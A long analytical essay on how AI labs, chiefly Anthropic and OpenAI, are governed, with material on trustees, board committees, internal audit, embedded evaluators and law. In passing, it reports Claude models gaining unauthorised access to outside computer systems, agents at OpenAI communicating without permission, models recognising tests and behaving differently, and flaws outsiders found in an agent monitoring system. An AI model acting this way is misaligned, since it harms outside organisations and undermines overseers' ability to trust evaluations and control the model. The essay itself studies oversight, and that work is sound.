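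The trustees answer to few people. Morley and colleagues say that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of two states supervise it on the public's behalf. Morley and colleagues mention no public official with a similar role for Anthropic's trust.

### The people in the seats

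The table shows the directors that loops listed on October 7, 2026, and the trustees that Kahn (2026) listed two weeks later in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

| Name | Field | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI research | Director and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Operations, risk and AI policy | Director, chair of the board and president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital | Director elected by earlier investors |
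| Reed Hastings | Technology and media; co-founder of Netflix | Director elected by the trust |
| Chris Liddell | Corporate finance and government | Director elected by the trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Medicine; chief executive of Novartis | Director elected by the trust |
| Vacant since May | | Director elected by the trust |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Chair of the trust |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Trustee |
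| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustee |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics | Trustee |
| Vacant since August | | Trustee |

The empty seat on the board left the trust's directors without a majority for at least four months, although the trust had the right to elect one. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had also appointed, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left the trust with three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

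The chair is another weak point. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, and she also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board. The trust's power is meant to make the board more independent, but it also allows Anthropic to put its president on this committee. Hastings, the lead independent director, gives the independent directors some counterweight, and only independent directors sit on the audit and pay committees.

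In 2023 Anthropic said that its trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October all had distinguished careers, and three had backgrounds in these fields, but none had made a career of AI safety. The first five trustees had included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Of the four, Stubbs is the closest to the technology. He uses AI every day in his research, has written about how to reproduce results when models give different answers to the same question, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence. He could probably learn to question a safety test well, though that would not give him the experience of designing one.

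Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", which seems right about its membership. Limited knowledge of AI safety matters less for trustees than it would for directors, because the trust's main job is to choose people, and a former central banker may judge character very well. But trustees who know little about AI safety may not notice that the directors they choose also know little about it.

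The trustees' independence also has limits. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. By August he had left it to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Cuéllar was well qualified for both posts, and his move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. Trustees also have to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, and they serve one-year terms.

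### A safety committee of a drug executive and a financier

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell.

Narasimhan is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is relevant experience for overseeing an AI lab. A drug company has to convince a sceptical regulator that a product is safe before selling it. It gives the drug to a few people before many, and keeps looking for harm afterwards. In many large trials, an independent committee sees the results before the company does and can advise the company to stop the trial. Someone who has worked under these rules should be uncomfortable when a lab grades its own safety tests, and should ask which outsiders have seen the raw results. He will also have seen a company abandon a product after spending heavily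 on it.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Drug regulators have decades of experience, whereas governments are only starting to learn how to judge AI models. A drug trial takes years, but a lab may release several models in one year. A drug has no effect until someone takes it, but some AI models have broken into real computer systems while engineers were still testing them. AI models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

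Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, worked in Donald Trump's White House. His finance experience should help him judge what a six-month pause would cost Anthropic, which AI researchers could easily underestimate. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on thezvi, Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and cannot cancel most of it. That averages about $1 billion a week, whether or not the next model is safe enough to release. Silicon Valley Bank's directors found that almost every remedy was expensive once the bank had bought its long-term bonds. Anthropic's directors could end up in a similar position if they approve computing contracts that the company can afford only by growing quickly.

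No one on the committee can judge a technical explanation. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a letter to Congress, the company described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. That account comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

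If engineers set up the tests badly, they can fix the settings and carry on, but if the models were pursuing goals nobody intended, the fault may lie in how the company trained them and could reappear elsewhere. A doctor and a financier can ask who checked the explanation and how, but they would struggle to tell from the evidence which explanation was right. They would need help from someone independent of the managers, such as the embedded evaluators to whom Anthropic gave access in October.

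The directors with the relevant knowledge are managers. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, as central to developing training with human feedback. Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Both probably understand AI risk far better than most chief executives understand their companies' main dangers. But Boeing's board also relied on the man it was overseeing for engineering judgment, and Tokyo Electric's board was full of experts on its own plants. Anthropic's outside directors are close to the extreme case of a technically narrow board, because none of them has worked on making AI systems safe.

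The committee also has only two members. If they worked the usual hours for outside directors, they would have fewer than 500 hours a year between them for all board work. Narasimhan also runs Novartis full-time.

### What directors and trustees hear

Under the 2023 agreement, trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The right is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for. A right to request documents would not have helped OpenAI's safety committee in the summer of 2026 if its members did not know that agents were communicating without permission.

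The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, which, according to loops, include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It seems more accurate to say that the trustees can learn of such a decision in time for the directors they elected to block it.

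Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has given the board and the trust another source of information. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a more capable model had enough safeguards for the company to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision and the evidence for it. The directors did not have to approve that decision, but they did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

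That arrangement left the decision to two managers. The responsible scaling officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder who is now one of the seven people behind the founders' share. Directors would have learned of a dangerous release in time to object, if they could follow the evidence. OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power because the company needs its consent.

Calvin complains that version 3 of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. If the rule about changing the policy still applied, the directors approved this after consulting the trust. One argument for the change is that a lab that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a fixed commitment is especially useful to directors without technical knowledge. Silicon Valley Bank's directors, for example, could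 have asked why managers had not produced the plan required when the bank broke a limit. A layperson would find it much harder to challenge a manager who had promised only to use good judgment.

Five weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The choice was costly, and Amodei said that no incident had forced it. But the delay alone is evidence that the chief executive is cautious, not that the board is effective. The directors or trustees would deserve credit if they had pressed for the delay, or if training could not start in January without their agreement.

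### A power that nobody has tested

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects can, as any board can. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published shortly after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson stressed that the trust would lack this power even once it had its majority on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same in the 2026 prospectus.

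Suppose the trustees came to believe the company was about to release a dangerous model. They would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who agreed. If all seven seats were filled, four votes would then be enough for an ordinary decision, though Gioino reports that some decisions need more. The founders and employees could try to overrule the trust, and employees could threaten to leave. The trustees would need to be very sure of their facts before starting such a dispute, and they would have to get most of those facts from the managers they were opposing.

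Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to the company while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Hadfield has the better argument, because Anthropic's directors can dismiss a popular chief executive and employees can still rebel. The main difference from OpenAI is that Anthropic has agreed rules for overruling the trust, so a dispute might end in a vote rather than a mass resignation.

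The trust has elected directors, but so far no public dispute has shown whether it could elect someone the founders opposed, and no director it elected has publicly halted a model against management's wishes. Anthropic's managers may have been careful enough that no one needed to, but the record is equally consistent with trustees who would not intervene or would not know when to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, calls the trust and board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The charge of opacity is the best supported, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for more than three years while presenting the trust as a check on its own conduct.

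In October 2026 the trustees had two seats to fill, one on the board and one among themselves. They could have answered some of the criticism, without confronting anyone, by giving either seat to someone who had spent a career on AI safety.

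## How AI labs differ from the other firms, and which remedies fit them

An AI safety expert in one of Anthropic's empty seats would bring the kind of knowledge that the boards of BP and Silicon Valley Bank lacked. But lessons from older industries apply only partly to AI labs. The labs' products change much faster, experts disagree about how to tell whether those products are safe, and no government agency keeps inspectors at the labs as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. Many of the people a lab's failure would hurt also have no dealings with the lab.

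### How quickly a board's knowledge goes out of date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. It tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that the best models complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

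Suppose a lab's directors meet every quarter. In January, managers tell them the lab's best model can complete tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Meeting | Doublings since January | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 8 hours |
| April | 0.83 | 14 hours |
| July | 1.67 | 25 hours |
| October | 2.5 | 45 hours |
| Next January | 3.33 | 81 hours |

At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about 1.8-fold between board meetings and tenfold in a year, from one day's work to two weeks' work. Silicon Valley Bank's assets took three years to grow 3.7-fold, and its directors did not keep up. Task length grows that much in about seven months. Assets and task length are different quantities, but a lab's directors clearly have much less time to learn.

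The growth in task length does not show how much the risk has grown, because task length does not indicate whether a model will misbehave, whether safeguards will stop it or how much damage it could do. Risk might hardly change for a year and then jump when a model first becomes able to defeat an important safeguard.

The estimates are also rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real, messy work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. These are good reasons to doubt forecasts about the whole economy, but they are less reassuring for a lab's directors, because the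 labs' best-known incidents involved hacking, which depends heavily on programming.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

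A board could respond by meeting more often, but it would probably do better to tie its meetings to advances in what models can do. For example, managers might have to report whenever task length had grown by half, which would be about every two months at the current rate. Anthropic's safety policy has moved some way in this direction. Version 3 requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to sign off on large advances at set points, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, although the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

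### Disputed measures and distant victims

BP's directors could have asked how often a refinery's safety valves failed their tests. AI labs have no equally settled measure of whether a model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic's next report, in August, covered models up to mid-July. METR agreed that their risk was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

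Silicon Valley Bank's limits were numbers, so a layperson could see that the bank had broken them. At Anthropic, even specialists with access to private data could not agree whether the company had reached a threshold. METR also published its view on November 5, almost four months after the period it covered. At the rate METR itself reports, the length of tasks that AI can complete had doubled in that time. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had also become too easy to measure further improvement, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on rud.is, a commentator's blog.

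Lab directors also get less help from the government. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at least warned its directors in writing. No agency has a comparable team at an AI lab, and the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A lab's mistakes may harm complete outsiders. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. Each time, engineers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

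Boeing's passengers and Fukushima's evacuees were outsiders too, so this is partly a difference of degree. But an air crash is obvious immediately, while an AI lab can miss a harmful incident for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026. A search of about 141,000 records missed it, and the company found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. A board therefore cannot assume that it will hear about harm just because harm occurred.

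### What a public mission changes

A mission-based charter lets directors count harm to outsiders even if the company would never have to pay for it. Suppose a lab can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting three months for a new safeguard. Without the safeguard, the model might cause $20 billion of harm to other people, none of which the lab would pay for. Directors who considered only profit would release the model now, but directors who weighed harm to the public equally with profit would wait if they thought the chance of that harm was above 5%, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

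Now suppose managers put the chance at 2% when it is really 10%. The directors would calculate an expected harm of $400 million instead of $2 billion, and approve the release. They would make the wrong decision even though their charter gave them the right goal, because a charter doesn't give directors the information or skill to detect a wrong estimate.

The mission may influence managers more directly. In a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the delay had probably lost the company much of its lead over rivals. If so, Anthropic gave up a good deal of money for safety, but the decision is little evidence of whether its board could have forced a less willing chief executive to do the same.

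### More directors, and people to work for them

Adding directors is cheap for a large lab. At the average S&P 500 rate, four more would cost about $1.3 million a year. But studies of companies give little reason to expect a larger board to provide better oversight, and every new member makes it harder to call an urgent meeting.

Widening a board's expertise is more promising if the new director fills a real gap. The clearest gaps are in AI safety among Anthropic's outside directors and in accident prevention on OpenAI's safety committee. Since financial experts did not always make banks safer, a lab should prefer people whose careers rewarded them for preventing accidents. Suitable candidates are scarce because many people who understand the latest models work for a lab, own shares in one or have close friends at one.

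Paid staff would ease the shortage of time more than another director could. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff of its own. Ten specialists would supply about 20,000 hours of work a year, compared with roughly 1,200 from the committee's five members. At a generous $1 million each, they would cost $10 million a year. Anthropic has committed to spend more than that on computing every two hours, if its reported bill averages $1 billion a week.

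No study has tested such staff at an AI lab. Gilson and Gordon proposed something similar for ordinary companies in *Board 3.0*, but their argument is mostly theoretical. The best practical support comes from BP's expert adviser and INPO's eventual briefing of Peach Bottom's directors. The committee would have to hire, pay and dismiss its staff itself. Staff who expected to return to jobs under the lab's managers would have the same reason as other employees to soften their reports.

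### An internal audit that covers safety

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that labs should have an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the lab's way of managing risk works, look for weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for employees who want to raise concerns.

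Committee staff would help directors question a decision before they make it, while auditors would check whether the lab does what it says. Some of the auditors' work needs little knowledge of AI. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who regularly sent harmless test requests through every route to a model might have found such a gap in weeks.

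Schuett warns that internal auditors add friction, that managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors, for example, did little to protect it. A lab's board would therefore need to approve the audit plan, set the chief auditor's pay and meet that person without managers present.

Internal audit can suit fast-moving labs because the questions auditors ask stay the same when the model changes. Auditors can check whether someone switched on the monitoring, whether staff completed a test before a release, and whether anyone followed up an alert, without having to settle whether the model is dangerous.

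### Routes for employees

People close to the work often notice trouble first, as they did at Peach Bottom and before the Hugging Face break-in. An anonymous reporting channel costs very little to run. Its main drawbacks are the time spent on mistaken complaints and the risk that people will use it to expose secrets or settle scores.

A hotline works only if employees believe that using it will not end their careers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that changes to rules and laws would not be enough without a change in culture. Formal channels can still help, because rules can protect someone who speaks up inside a bad culture. But directors should check how often people use the hotline, and ask why if a lab with thousands of employees receives no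 safety complaints in a year.

Directors also need to hear from employees who have not made a complaint. They could speak privately to a few safety researchers before each board meeting and ask what worries them most. Each conversation takes an hour, and researchers can raise concerns without having to become whistleblowers.

### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI says outside groups have tested its models before release since GPT-4, but such tests reveal little about what happens while a lab trains models or uses them internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine more of that work. The table compares their terms, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers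 worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people with desks and company hardware | Varies: Apollo Research has six people for four months, Transluce has six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, data and records for an agreed task; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
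| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |
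| What staff reveal | METR can publish on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI's formal agreement |

METR has much better terms at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the arrangement announced in November falls well short. Boise State Public Radio reported OpenAI's reply that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, and those at the lowest of its three levels need approval to publish.

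Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. A part-time board needs that check more than any other, so the assessors cannot replace an internal audit.

Even limited access can be useful. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Two outsiders found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is good evidence that a lab's own staff overlook things.

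METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example of what an evaluator can tell a board. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that models pursuing unintended goals posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

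This was a light review based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms older than those in the table. To its credit, Anthropic asked for no redactions, though it could have vetoed the review. The finding should still worry Anthropic's directors. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, the finding will not be reassuring for long, since models are improving quickly. The directors would need to ask what will keep the risk low when the next model is more capable.

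METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other labs go faster and so increase the risk, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

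McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to keep some evidence from the public, but it does not apply to directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. A lab could give its outside directors every evaluator's full report and let them question the evaluators without managers in the room. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have formally adopted this practice. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood while the public got a summary, and it is unclear whether the safety committee saw the longer version. Anthropic's trustees may ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. INPO made a similar mistake at Peach Bottom, where its warnings went no further than the chief executive.

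Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but the labs give it access and free use of their models, as it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The labs also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the Federal Reserve had about 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2021, more than three times METR's team at Anthropic. A board could partly protect evaluators by requiring managers to get its consent before ending or narrowing an agreement.

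Evaluators who visit several labs can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Directors without technical training could learn a lot from hearing privately how their lab compares with the others. Nuclear chief executives hear this kind of private comparison at INPO's annual meeting.

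### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The plan must describe the internal governance that will ensure they carry it out, but the law does not prescribe that governance or require any director to understand AI.

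SB 53 requires a large developer to let staff who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and its responses with directors at least once a quarter. It need not show a report to a director whom the report accuses. The Hugging Face incident developed in about six weeks, so a quarterly summary could easily have come too late. A board should ask to see urgent reports within a day.

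The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives more detail on how a company should organise oversight. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Under the code, a board committee or other independent body should oversee the most serious risks, and an executive who is not also responsible for building the models should monitor those risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit should assure the board that the system works. These roles match the three lines of defence, though the code uses other names. The code also calls for enough money, staff and computing power for oversight, but leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide how much is enough.

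Both sets of rules rely heavily on documents that the companies write about themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding about models it uses internally. According to thezvi, Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53's penalties, at most $1 million per violation, are also too small to matter much to a company of Anthropic's size.

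### The best case for a small expert board

Five directors who understand the technology can meet within hours, whereas bank supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make Silicon Valley Bank fix its problems. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it almost quadruples in seven months. Legislators are usually even slower, and they may write rules for models that are no longer in use.

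Managers may also be more candid with a small board. They can show a few directors details they would redact from a public report, and a chief executive may find it easier to admit doubts to five people than to fifteen. A small board also makes it clear who is responsible. If five people must approve every dangerous experiment, none of them can easily assume that somebody else has read the evidence, and employees know whom to warn.

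The delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained are some evidence for this view. But the argument for it depends on conditions that few of the boards described so far have met: the experts must be independent of managers, have staff, and learn of danger through a channel that managers don't control. Without these conditions, a small board can still act quickly, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, but it would be acting on poor evidence.

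### Why a board cannot replace a regulator

Even an excellent board governs only one company. If its directors stop a dangerous project, a rival can continue with a similar one, and the directors know this when they vote. Calvin criticises Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is partly true, because a lab that falls far behind may lose its influence over the others. But every lab's directors could use the same argument to approve almost anything. A regulator can make all the labs stop at once, so that no company falls behind by being careful.

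Directors also get their seats from shareholders, trustees or one another, and the people a model might harm have no say in the choice. A good charter can tell directors to consider those people but cannot make them do so. At both Peach Bottom and Boeing, a federal regulator finally stopped or limited the work.

Regulators fail too, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank, Boeing and Tokyo Electric. A new agency for AI would struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the labs, and it might rely on the companies to explain their own technology. These are strong reasons not to rely on a regulator alone, but they do not mean that a board can replace one.

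A regulator could also improve board oversight at modest cost by requiring labs to accept evaluators they did not choose and to send the evaluators' full reports to the regulator and the outside directors on the same day. The directors would then know that a regulator with the power to stop the work had read the same warnings.
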